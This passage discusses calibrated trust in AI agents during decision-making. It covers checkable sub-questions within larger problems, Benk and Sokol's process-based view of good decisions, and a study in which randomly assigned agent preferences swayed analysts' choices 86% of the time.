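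Most large problems contain smaller ones with right answers, even when the large problem has no answer to look up. The analysts who had to choose a measure of productivity could check whether the agent's code calculated it correctly. A lawyer deciding on the best strategy for a case can find out whether a precedent exists. Someone who accepts wrong answers to these smaller questions will do badly however carefully she has thought about her goals. Calibrated trust is therefore necessary for these parts of a decision, though it isn't enough for the whole.

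Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy. They admit this is hard to accept when the result is bad, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her head injury. But researchers can measure part of the process without knowing the right answer, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did by assigning the agent's preferences at random. A developer could use the same method to test a remedy, such as having the agent explain both options before stating its preference, and see whether analysts still choose the option it favours 86% of the time.
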